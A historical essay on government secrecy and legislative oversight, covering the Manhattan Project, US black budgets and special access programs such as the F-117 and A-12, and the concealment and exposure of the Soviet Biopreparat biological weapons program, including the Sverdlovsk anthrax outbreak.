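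In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to the university library to look for replies to a paper he had written with a colleague. The two had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside trigger, and Flerov expected other scientists to respond. He found no replies in the American journals and almost nothing else about fission, and the leading American specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

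Flerov could interpret the gap in the journals only because he knew who had been publishing in the field and what they would naturally have written next. He could infer the subject of the secret work and some of the people doing it, but not how large the effort was, where it was, or whether it was succeeding.

Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on British atomic research since the autumn of 1941, so the government in Moscow had grounds for suspicion besides Flerov's letter when it ordered a small program in September 1942. The letter's effect is therefore easy to exaggerate. Not everyone who could have noticed the gap in published research drew the same conclusion as Flerov. The leading German physicists, whom the British held in a country house in 1945, were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

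Censoring individual papers protected their contents but created this signal. A less conspicuous policy would have required the scientists to keep publishing harmless work on related subjects, which would have taken time from the bomb.

### Soviet agents inside the laboratories

By the time Flerov wrote his letter, the Soviet Union was an American ally with many diplomats and trade officials in the United States, some of whom were intelligence officers. In October 1942 a Communist Party leader on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, to keep his job so he could learn about the laboratory's secret work. Employees passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The FBI and Army counterintelligence discovered this by February 1943. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some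 of them into harmless posts where it could watch them.

In early 1944, a Soviet agent trained as an engineer made contact with employees of the project's Chicago laboratory. He had passed on considerable technical information before the FBI found out in April. The most damaging espionage took place at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team there, had been helping Soviet intelligence since 1941, and in June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant in the workshops, supplied sketches and other information. American counterintelligence did not learn of any spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

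Soviet intelligence was learning about the project while officials were keeping it from Congress. Four months before Stimson asked Truman to stop his inquiry, those officials already knew that the Soviet Union was collecting information about the project. By February 1945, when Patterson was deciding whether to let Engel see what the roads had cost, Soviet intelligence had sources in the laboratory that was designing the bomb. When Truman, as president, told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it.

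A foreign government thus learned much more about the bomb than most of the legislators who funded it. Engel had to question Patterson and Groves, who could decline to answer, while Soviet officers went to physicists and technicians, some of whom wanted the Soviet Union to have the information.

### Secrecy and consent

Bush's case for secrecy was serious. In 1942 American scientists believed that Germany might be ahead of them, and public hearings on a uranium project would have revealed to the German government that the Americans thought a bomb feasible. Legislators also sometimes talked about the project. Truman mentioned it to a constituent, and one of the seven leaders, whom Stimson had good reason to consider discreet, apparently told a reporter. Project security found no Axis espionage against the bomb during the war, and Japan had no warning of the bomb.

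Congress arguably did consent. Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no part, and stresses that the seven leaders made the project possible by finding money for it. They came from both parties, had their colleagues' confidence and knew what they were approving. The German cabinet had refused even this much when it rejected Saemisch's committee of party leaders.

But Roosevelt had authorized the full-scale plants 14 months before Stimson met Rayburn, and by the time of that meeting, refusing the money would have meant abandoning half-built factories during the war. The leaders heard the case for the bomb from the three men who most wanted it funded, and they could not consult their own experts or discuss the request with the colleagues who normally examined military spending.

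The original justification for the secrecy also weakened while the secrecy continued. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was far from having a bomb. Preserving surprise against Japan was still a reason to keep the project from the public, but it was a weaker reason for refusing to tell members of an appropriations subcommittee, in closed session, what $1.2 billion had bought. They had known for some time that the project existed, and none of them had exposed it.

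It therefore seems reasonable to defend hiding the bomb from the public but to doubt that the secret had to be limited to so few legislators. Telling a dozen more appropriators would have added some risk, but probably little compared with the risk from the thousands of scientists and engineers, among whom the Soviet Union found its spies. The greater risk to the project may have been the one Bush feared, that an informed committee would reject it. Secrecy meant to avoid such a rejection does more than protect a decision from the enemy, because it also prevents the people entitled to make that decision from making it.

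Most of Congress did not know about the project until the government disclosed it. On 12 August 1945, six days after the announcement about Hiroshima, the administration released the Smyth Report, which explained the project's science and organization in general terms. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) opened hearings on 27 November. Its members could question the people who had built the bomb and help decide who would control atomic energy, but only after the United States had used the weapon twice.

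## American black budgets and the law on secret programs since 1945

During the war, a few officials and congressional leaders arranged the Manhattan Project's funding among themselves, under no law written for the purpose. After the war, Congress gave similar arrangements a permanent legal basis. The journalist Tim Weiner, whose book *Blank Check* Edmondson discusses in her Statecraft interview, argues that the American black budget began with the 1944 request for "expediting production" and spread during the Cold War to many activities under many headings. The CIA's *Background of the Confidential Funds Authority of the Central Intelligence Agency* lists examples of secret spending going back to the American Revolution, but those earlier funds had not paid for a secret weapons industry.

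### The CIA Act and the missing accounts

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947 and gave it its financial powers in the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. The act, still in force, lets the agency spend money without regard to the laws and regulations that govern other federal spending. The director can account for confidential, extraordinary or emergency spending just by signing a certificate for the amount, in place of the usual contracts and receipts.

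Another provision, in the U.S. Code's *General authorities*, helps hide where the CIA's money comes from. It allows the agency to receive funds from other agencies, with the approval of the White House budget office, regardless of other laws on moving money between appropriations. Congress can therefore vote the money to the Department of Defense, which passes it on. The German navy's "B" budget also drew on items in the published budget, but the Reichstag had never agreed to that. Congress approved the American method in a public law, although most members did not know the sums involved.

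Congress has since required the director to notify the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees within 30 days of a "novel and significant" expenditure under the agency's general spending powers, according to a later text of the U.S. Code.

The Constitution requires the government to publish a regular account of all public money. William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, wrote to the Treasury to ask whether the CIA Act cast doubt on the department's published account. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted, Richardson sued after officials replied that they had no other information and declined to ask the attorney general whether the act was constitutional.

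Richardson lost *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974) in the U.S. Supreme Court, by five votes to four according to EBSCO's *United States v. Richardson*. The court held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because the secrecy harmed him no more than it did any other taxpayer. It therefore did not decide whether the secret accounts were constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that if nobody could sue, the matter probably belonged to Congress and ultimately to the voters. But voters and most members of Congress would have to judge the spending without the accounts Richardson had asked for.

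Since 2007 the government has had to publish one budget figure a year for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and other national agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence traces this requirement to a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. The Pentagon also publishes a total for the Military Intelligence Program, which serves the armed forces, although the Congressional Research Service notes that no statute requires it to.

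| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, appropriated | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026, requested | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The 2025 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* and the 2026 figures from the Congressional Research Service. The 2027 requests appear in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Department of Defense. Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for the Military Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, somewhat less than requested, according to Newsroom America's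 *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

The military request for 2027 is $16.4 billion higher than the one for 2026, an increase of almost half. The department attributes the increase only to the secretary's "strategic priorities" and keeps all further detail classified, so outsiders cannot tell what the money is for. The totals also leave out most spending on secret weapons, because the armed services pay for those from their own research and procurement accounts.

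### The stealth fighter

The best known of these weapons was Lockheed's F-117, a single-seat attack aircraft made of flat panels that reflected radar away from its source. The first of two small demonstrators flew in December 1977, and the Air Force ordered the full-size aircraft in November 1978. It first flew in June 1981 and was ready for combat in October 1983, but the government did not acknowledge it until 10 November 1988. By then the Air Force had received most of the 59 it would buy. The program cost more than $6 billion.

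In August 1980, after a series of press leaks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States could build aircraft that radar had great difficulty detecting. Republicans accused the Carter administration of giving away a military secret to win votes. The capability was now public, but the Air Force continued to hide the existence, appearance, number and bases of one particular model.

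The Air Force kept its F-117s at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada, where they stayed in closed hangars by day and flew only at night. The unit also flew the A-7, an older attack plane, which provided a cover story for its pilots and base. These measures worked well against satellites and passing observers but could not prevent accidents. In July 1986, Major Ross Mulhare died when his F-117 crashed in a national forest near Bakersfield, California, and started a brush fire. Armed guards sealed off the area, and the Air Force refused to identify the aircraft. Newspapers concluded that it was probably the stealth fighter.

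That same summer, the model company Testor began selling a plastic kit of the "F-19", its guess at the secret aircraft. A House subcommittee was examining how Lockheed had lost track of many classified documents. One member, Ron Wyden, complained that shops were selling models of something he was not allowed to see as a member of Congress.

The kit had smooth curves and looked nothing like the real aircraft. Reporters and hobbyists had worked out that a stealth fighter existed and roughly where it flew, but they did not know its shape, number or performance, the details a Soviet air-defense designer would have needed most. The aircraft's existence was officially secret for ten years but known after about five, while its design stayed secret until the Air Force chose to reveal it. By 1988 the restrictions were hampering pilots, who could not train by day or with other units, so the Pentagon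 released a single blurred photograph.

A small number of legislators on the defense committees knew about the F-117 and funded it throughout. Supporters of special access programs often cite the F-117 because it entered service reasonably quickly and worked.

### The A-12

In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, under a contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Neither company had put a stealth aircraft into production. They later said that they had expected the government to share what other companies had learned from the F-117 and the B-2 bomber, and that it had not done so.

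On 26 April 1990, after reviewing the Pentagon's main aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 should continue. Five weeks later the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be at least a year late, that the cost would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, and that the aircraft, which was seriously overweight, would not meet some of its specifications.

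The Navy asked one of its lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to investigate. He found that the contractors and the Navy's program managers had been much more optimistic in their reports to superiors than the evidence justified. Before Cheney testified, cost analysts in the Navy and in his own department had projected large overruns, but nobody had given him their figures. Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had spent about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

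Secrecy was only part of the explanation. Beach put much of the blame on pressure to report good news, which also affects unclassified programs. But special access rules made the problem worse by limiting how many analysts could see the data, and they left the trade press with little to report. Wyden complained that Congress could not see the F-117. With the A-12, even the head of the department did not know the state of the program, though he had full authority to inspect it, and he passed on to Congress what his subordinates had told him.

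The secrecy also outlasted the aircraft. The contractors and the government fought over the money for more than twenty years. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not decide whether the government had wrongly withheld stealth knowledge from the contractors, because doing so would expose military secrets. The ruling left each side with the money it already had. They settled in 2014 for $400 million in goods and services.

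### The reporting law

Congress passed the main law on special access programs, section 119 of title 10, in December 1987. By then the F-117 had been ready for combat for four years, and the government still had not acknowledged it. The first reports to the defense committees had to describe every program already under way and give the total budget for each of the five previous years, according to the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (1995), which suggests that even those committees had not been fully informed.

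1. By 1 February, the secretary of defense reports each new special access program to the defense committees, with the reason for the extra secrecy, an estimate of the total cost, and a list of existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission.
2. By 1 March, the secretary reports on all the programs. Besides the descriptions and past costs, this report must forecast each program's total cost and its cost in the current year, the coming budget year and the four years after that.
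3. No program may start until the committees have received notice of it and 30 days have passed. Congress added this rule in 1990.
4. The secretary normally gives the committees 14 days' notice before declassifying a program or changing its classification.
5. The secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. The decision must be made case by case, and the secretary must give the missing information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee.

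The defense committees are each chamber's armed services committee, appropriations committee and defense appropriations subcommittee. A waiver can therefore reduce the audience to at most 12 people, and fewer when one person holds two of the posts. That is closer to the seven leaders who knew about the bomb in 1944 than to today's 535 voting members of Congress. However, the audience includes the minority party, and a program cannot lawfully grow as large as the Manhattan Project had before anyone in Congress hears of it.

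The waiver clause covers the reports but does not mention the 30-day wait, so the secretary still has to notify the committees before a waived program begins. But the law does not list what that notice must contain, so a short one could satisfy it. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, which covers the agency that makes nuclear weapons, allows an exception to the 30-day wait.

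The annual reports may also no longer be required. An editorial note in the U.S. Code lists them among the requirements that a 2016 law ended on 31 December 2021, although the text was still in the code's *Special access programs* section in August 2026. Unless another law has renewed the duty, the committees now rely on habit and their control of funding to get the two reports, but the department must still observe the 30-day wait.

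Other laws close some of the ways around section 119. The Pentagon can protect secrets through "alternative compensatory control measures", which restrict access without creating a special access program, but it must now report on these in almost as much detail as it does on special access programs. A rule summarized in the U.S. Code bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting the defense committees off from classified programs they had access to when Congress passed its defense policy act for fiscal 2022.

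The 30-day rule applies only to starting a program, which still leaves a gap for weapons defined by their software. If officials changed what an existing program was building, for example by removing the authorization checks from a drone that Congress already knew about, section 119 would not require a new notice. The change might appear in the next annual report, but only if the "brief description" of the program was detailed enough to include it.

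### What a member can do under a waiver

A committee leader who learns of a waived program still has power over it. The leader can question officials in closed session, object in writing, and try to reduce or end the funding. Committees set the amounts for secret programs in classified annexes to their spending and policy bills, without naming the programs in the public text. Officials who expect to need more money next year have good reason to take the leader seriously.

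A leader who objects to a program cannot explain why to most of the people whose votes would be needed, and normally cannot discuss it with colleagues outside the small group, personal staff or independent experts. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney about a secret surveillance program known to only a few leaders. He wrote by hand because he could not involve a typist. He told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without consulting staff or counsel he could not fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy, which later proved that he had objected, but the letter changed nothing at the time. This was an intelligence program rather than a weapons program, but a leader briefed under section 119 is in much the same position.

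Public disclosure is legally safer for a legislator than for anyone else with a clearance. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But either chamber of Congress can punish its own members, and a member who reveals a secret will probably not be told others.

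Members of Congress sometimes object to a secret program in public without naming it. In December 2004 Rockefeller told the Senate that he opposed a very expensive classified program as wasteful and unjustified, and he and three other Democrats refused to sign the final version of the intelligence bill. Within days, newspapers identified the program as a satellite designed to be hard to detect. The intelligence committee had already tried to end it, but the appropriators had kept funding it. The matter reached the public only because senators who all knew about the program disagreed openly. The government reportedly canceled it in 2007.

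### Auditors and altered accounts

An auditor with a security clearance still needs separate admission to each special access program. The secretary of defense can stop an audit by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, may examine spending supported only by an official's certificate. But *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers*, a section of the U.S. Code, generally limits disclosure of the results to the president or the head of the agency. If a discrepancy remains unresolved, the comptroller general may tell certain congressional committees.

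Outsiders have to rely on the published accounts, which agencies have been allowed to alter since 2018 to protect secrets. In August 2016, as it prepared for its first full audit, the Pentagon told the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes the accounting rules for federal agencies, that following the ordinary rules would expose classified information. The board responded with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018), which permits the alterations.

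The standard allows an agency to show money from one line of its accounts in a different line without explanation, provided that the overall result stays the same. The agency may also omit notes that other rules require. An organization may be left out of one department's accounts and included in another's, even if this changes the results of both. Classified interpretations can allow further changes, and according to FASAB's *Classified Activities*, only cleared people with a need to know may read them. The board held two closed reading sessions for cleared officials in the summer of 2018, according to Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018).

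Every agency must print the same statement that accounting standards allow such changes, and no agency may disclose whether it has made any. The board argued that an admission would show readers which agencies had something to hide and in which years.

The Pentagon's inspector general objected that unacknowledged changes would make the statements less useful and let financial managers report figures arbitrarily. The accounting firm Kearney & Company proposed blacking out the secret parts instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018). Kearney's proposal would have helped legislators more, because they could see that a blacked-out line hid something and ask about it, whereas a plausible figure under the wrong heading would give them no reason to ask. But the board was right that foreign intelligence services would see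 the blacked-out lines too.

The Federation also describes a signals intelligence program called Vesper Lillet, which nominally belonged to the Department of Health and Human Services but which the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Security Agency ran. It came to public notice in 2018 through a fraud indictment. A legislator checking the defense budget would have had no reason to look for it among health programs.

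Auditors with the right clearances can learn more than the public, because the board expects agencies to tell them where and how they have applied the standard and to keep accurate records for them to check. The board dropped a proposal to explicitly require those records, reasoning that accounting standards do not usually go into such detail.

### The ninth failed audit

The Pentagon as a whole has never passed an audit. It failed for the ninth year in a row on 16 November 2026, according to *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (The Straits Times, 2026). Of the 25 parts of the department with their own audits, 14 passed, up from 11 a year earlier, and these hold 56 percent of its assets. The department's count includes opinions it does not expect until January and February 2027, according to its own announcement, *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions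 Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (Newsroom America, 2026). Two of those opinions are for intelligence agencies whose audit reports are classified.

Days later the department's inspector general listed a clean audit among its most pressing challenges, according to *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (Sampson, 2026). The law requires the department to get one for fiscal 2028. From fiscal 2027 an outside accounting firm will conduct the audits under the inspector general's supervision, according to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*.

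These failures usually take the form of a "disclaimer of opinion", meaning that the auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts. The department's inspector general, DoW OIG (2026), gave that reason for the 2025 result and counted 26 material weaknesses, which are faults serious enough to let a large error go undetected. The causes are mostly mundane. The department runs 149 financial management systems, and some of the technology uses code that is 50 years old. Its records of F-35 fighter equipment did not match what was in the field.

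A disclaimer is therefore not evidence that money has been stolen or diverted to secret weapons. Totals of unsupported adjustments can also greatly overstate the money involved. For fiscal 2015 the inspector general found $6.5 trillion in such adjustments to the Army's accounts, although the Army's whole budget that year was about $120 billion. Clerks had corrected the same balances over and over without keeping the paperwork, so the total was many times larger than any sum the Army could have spent or hidden.

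But poor records do make it easier to hide money. A payment that matches no contract is a useful clue in well-kept accounts, but much less useful in a department where thousands of innocent payments don't match one either. GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress, told a House subcommittee that auditors had issued thousands of findings about the department's finances over 30 years. Anyone looking for a secret program among those findings would first have to rule out the ordinary mistakes.

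Even a clean financial audit of the Defense Department would not show whether Congress understood what it was buying. Auditors look for errors large enough to change a reasonable reader's judgment. The Congressional Research Service puts the department's reported assets at $4.65 trillion, and the entire F-117 program cost less than 0.2 percent of that. Auditors would also have no reason to object to a secret program if the department had recorded and supported its payments, and the published accounts could then lawfully show the money under another heading.

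### Whether committee access is enough

The strongest point in the system's favor is that the defense committees are told about most special access programs. Waivers are supposed to be the exception, and well over a hundred legislators sit on the committees that receive the ordinary reports. The committees have cleared professional staff, some of whom have followed the same programs for longer than the officers running them. They also have a fairly good record of keeping secrets. Edmondson, who covers Congress, thinks members of these sought-after committees tend to become more discreet as they gain seniority. More people now learn about a program than in 1944, and they learn earlier and have a legal right to the information.

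Committee members who have the right to read a secret report can still struggle to use it. They divide their time among several committees, their constituents and fundraising, and they usually have to read the most secret material in a guarded room and leave any notes behind. Most of their personal staff cannot go in with them. The committees have few specialists of their own, who must also cover the rest of a trillion-dollar defense budget. Legislators outside the committees are much worse off. The *Boston Globe* reported in 2006 that hardly any House members went to read the classified parts of the intelligence bills before voting on them. The secret briefings offered to all members can be very basic, according to Edmondson.

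The history of the B-2, a stealth bomber developed in secret during the 1980s, suggests that wider scrutiny can make a large difference. The Air Force planned to buy 132, and congressional committees funded development year after year. The Air Force showed the aircraft to the public in November 1988, and detailed costs became public in 1989, at around $500 million per bomber. Members of Congress who had never had a say in the program began to attack it, and the Air Force ended up with 21. The collapse of the Soviet Union accounts for much of that reduction, but the attacks in Congress began before the Berlin Wall fell, within months of the price becoming public.

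## The Soviet biological weapons program behind civilian laboratories, 1973–1992

A few members of Congress eventually knew about each of the secret American aircraft, but the Soviet legislature approved what the Communist Party leadership put before it and did not investigate the armed forces. When Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program, they had to conceal it from foreign governments, and they hid it inside a real civilian industry.

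### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to Leitenberg's testimony to a congressional hearing, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. The Soviet Union at first opposed the idea of a treaty but dropped its opposition in 1971. It then negotiated the final wording with the United States, and the two governments removed both provisions.

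The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, signed on 10 April 1972 and in force from March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It has no inspectors and no equivalent of the safeguards on nuclear material. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also allows work for protective purposes, such as an institute keeping dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, so an overseer had to show the purpose of the work to prove a violation.

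At the end of 1971, as diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet program. Soviet leaders seem to have doubted that the Americans had ended their own. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists the United States was still developing biological weapons.

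The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief. They had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the American program was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American program, but that did not persuade Soviet officials that none existed.

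### Biopreparat

The expanded program needed modern biology, in which the Soviet Union lagged, and a reason to build laboratories. Zilinskas describes two government edicts. A top-secret edict in 1971 ordered the military to develop the new biotechnology. In 1974 the government openly issued another, which promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry. The open edict gave the government a public explanation for the new institutes, their equipment and the thousands of scientists they hired.

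Many of these institutes belonged to Biopreparat, which was set up in 1973 and 1974 as a nominally civilian producer of medicines and vaccines but reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Officials called its cover story a "legend", but parts of it were true. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimated that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The Federation of American Scientists describes the staff as split about evenly between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes. Some of the medical work may have been meant to protect Soviet troops, which could explain part of the difference between the two estimates. On either estimate, a visitor to Biopreparat would have found real medical research.

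Estimates of the program's size vary widely. The Federation gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories. Davis puts Biopreparat's staff at 50,000 or more, at 52 sites, with perhaps another 15,000 people in defense ministry facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, gives 65,000. That is the sum of Davis's two figures, so the two high estimates may not be independent.

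Much of the disagreement is over what to count. Davis's 52 sites include workshops, garages and cover operations. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across several ministries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about 50 centers that gave "all or part" of their work to the program. A vaccine institute with one secret department could reasonably be included or left out.

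The production plan also made the program harder to detect. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight plants that were to begin making weapons material only if the government expected a major war. In peacetime, an overseer would have found spare industrial capacity at such a plant but no large stockpile to prove its purpose.

The treaty had made the program illegal, so officials classified it more highly than nuclear weapons, and few people knew about it, even on the General Staff. Senior managers at Biopreparat were not cleared to know how the leadership had made its decisions or how the armed forces planned to use the weapons.

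### What Western services could see

The United States had suspected Soviet biological weapons work long before Biopreparat existed. *Enigma of Soviet BW*, an in-house CIA article from the 1960s, describes how analysts searched Soviet scientific journals and military writing and found only defensive work. They also questioned traveling experts but learned nothing new. Then photographs of what looked like a test range seemed "for a time" to confirm their worst suspicions.

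The photographs were largely inconclusive because buildings used for biological weapons have few distinctive features. A laboratory that handles dangerous microbes needs the same sealed rooms and filtered air whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon. Even an inspector inside the building may be unable to tell which it is making.

Western governments also put less effort into detecting biological weapons programs. After 1972, according to Davis, a former British intelligence analyst, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired the staff who understood the subject. As late as 1979, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Officials were preoccupied with nuclear weapons, and many assumed that no other country would want biological weapons if the United States had given them up as useless.

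In the 1980s the CIA studied published Soviet biotechnology research and inferred that the military might have begun testing new weapons by 1981, but it acknowledged that its data did not "incontrovertibly" connect the research with the testing it had observed. By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had a much stronger reason for suspicion than the existence of laboratory buildings. Its *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, published that year, told the public that the United States had monitored the Soviet program "for decades".

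### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, and Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled contaminated meat. The cover story was plausible because the disease had been present among livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and animals had also died that spring. City authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and officials at road checkpoints confiscated and burned it.

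Western governments learned of the deaths about six months later, from Russian émigrés. Wampler and Blanton published the declassified reports in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001). In October 1979 the CIA had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute, but judged the evidence insufficient. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt claimed that thousands had died. Early in 1980 it reported an explosion at a military installation, and larger British and German papers then covered the story.

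American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They had held this material for months, but had no reason to search it for signs of an epidemic until they heard the émigrés' stories. They found roadblocks and what appeared to be decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited.

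In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that an accident had occurred at a facility that analysts had long suspected. It found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active biological weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but did not think there was enough evidence of current production.

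Some of the supporting detail was wrong. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 took the almost exclusive use of soldiers to deal with the outbreak as a sign of a military accident, but later investigators found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical and public health work. Other sources blamed a gas explosion or an explosion at a chemical factory.

### The argument over tainted meat

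The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was skeptical. Much of the evidence was second-hand reporting from Soviet doctors, and none of it pointed to intestinal anthrax, although American analysts thought some of the later victims had eaten infected meat. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had noticed nothing unusual.

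Other scientists pointed out that even a release from Compound 19 might have come from lawful vaccine research. The agencies' credibility also suffered from a separate accusation that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Scientists including Meselson found that the supposed toxin samples were bee droppings.

In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak argued in the United States that tainted meat had caused it. They reported 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 infected through the skin. All 64 who died had the intestinal form. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", though he wanted further investigation, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. But the CIA thought the explanation was fabricated. The Soviet side had to explain, for example, why most of the dead were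 men, and did so partly by saying that the head of a household got the largest portion of meat.

The CIA, not Meselson, was right about the accident, but neither could prove from outside what had happened, because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

### Mapping the victims

Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the epidemic without the confiscated records. The researchers began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, surviving hospital lists, notes from 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and survivors. This gave them usable information on 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

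Russian pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported their finding that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. This contradicted the meat story but did not show where the spores had come from.

To find the source, the team mapped where patients had been during the day in the first week of April 1979. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometers from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. Beyond the city, animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

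Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip made it possible to date the release. They had attended military reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April at a base inside it. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

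Their conclusion rested on several kinds of evidence that fit together well, and it did not depend on émigrés' rumors or a confession. It also explained why people kept falling ill for about six weeks. American analysts had thought this required a second source of infection, but animal experiments showed that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease.

The study could not establish what the staff of Compound 19 had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the release had been between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons specialists thought it must have been several pounds, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated as much as 10 kilograms. The estimates depend heavily on how few spores can infect a person, which nobody knows precisely. According to Wampler and Blanton, people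 from the Soviet program later said that the compound had been producing anthrax and that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

Russian military officials continued to deny it. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, and suggested that sabotage was the most likely explanation. But the government's own list of the dead included five people who lived in Compound 19.

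### Pasechnik's defection

The accident drew attention to a military site in one city but did not expose Biopreparat's civilian institutes. Soviet leaders responded by moving the anthrax work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The program continued for another decade before one of its senior scientists told a foreign government about it.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to the British embassy in Paris during a work trip and asked for asylum. He described a network far larger than Western services had suspected. He said that the apparently civilian institutes were working together on weapons, and he said who was in charge, neither of which any photograph had shown.

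*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes Kremlin papers showing that in January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The ministry withdrew the wording the next day, and two Central Committee officials complained that the diplomat responsible had "no right to disclose" the subject to the 15 people who received his draft.

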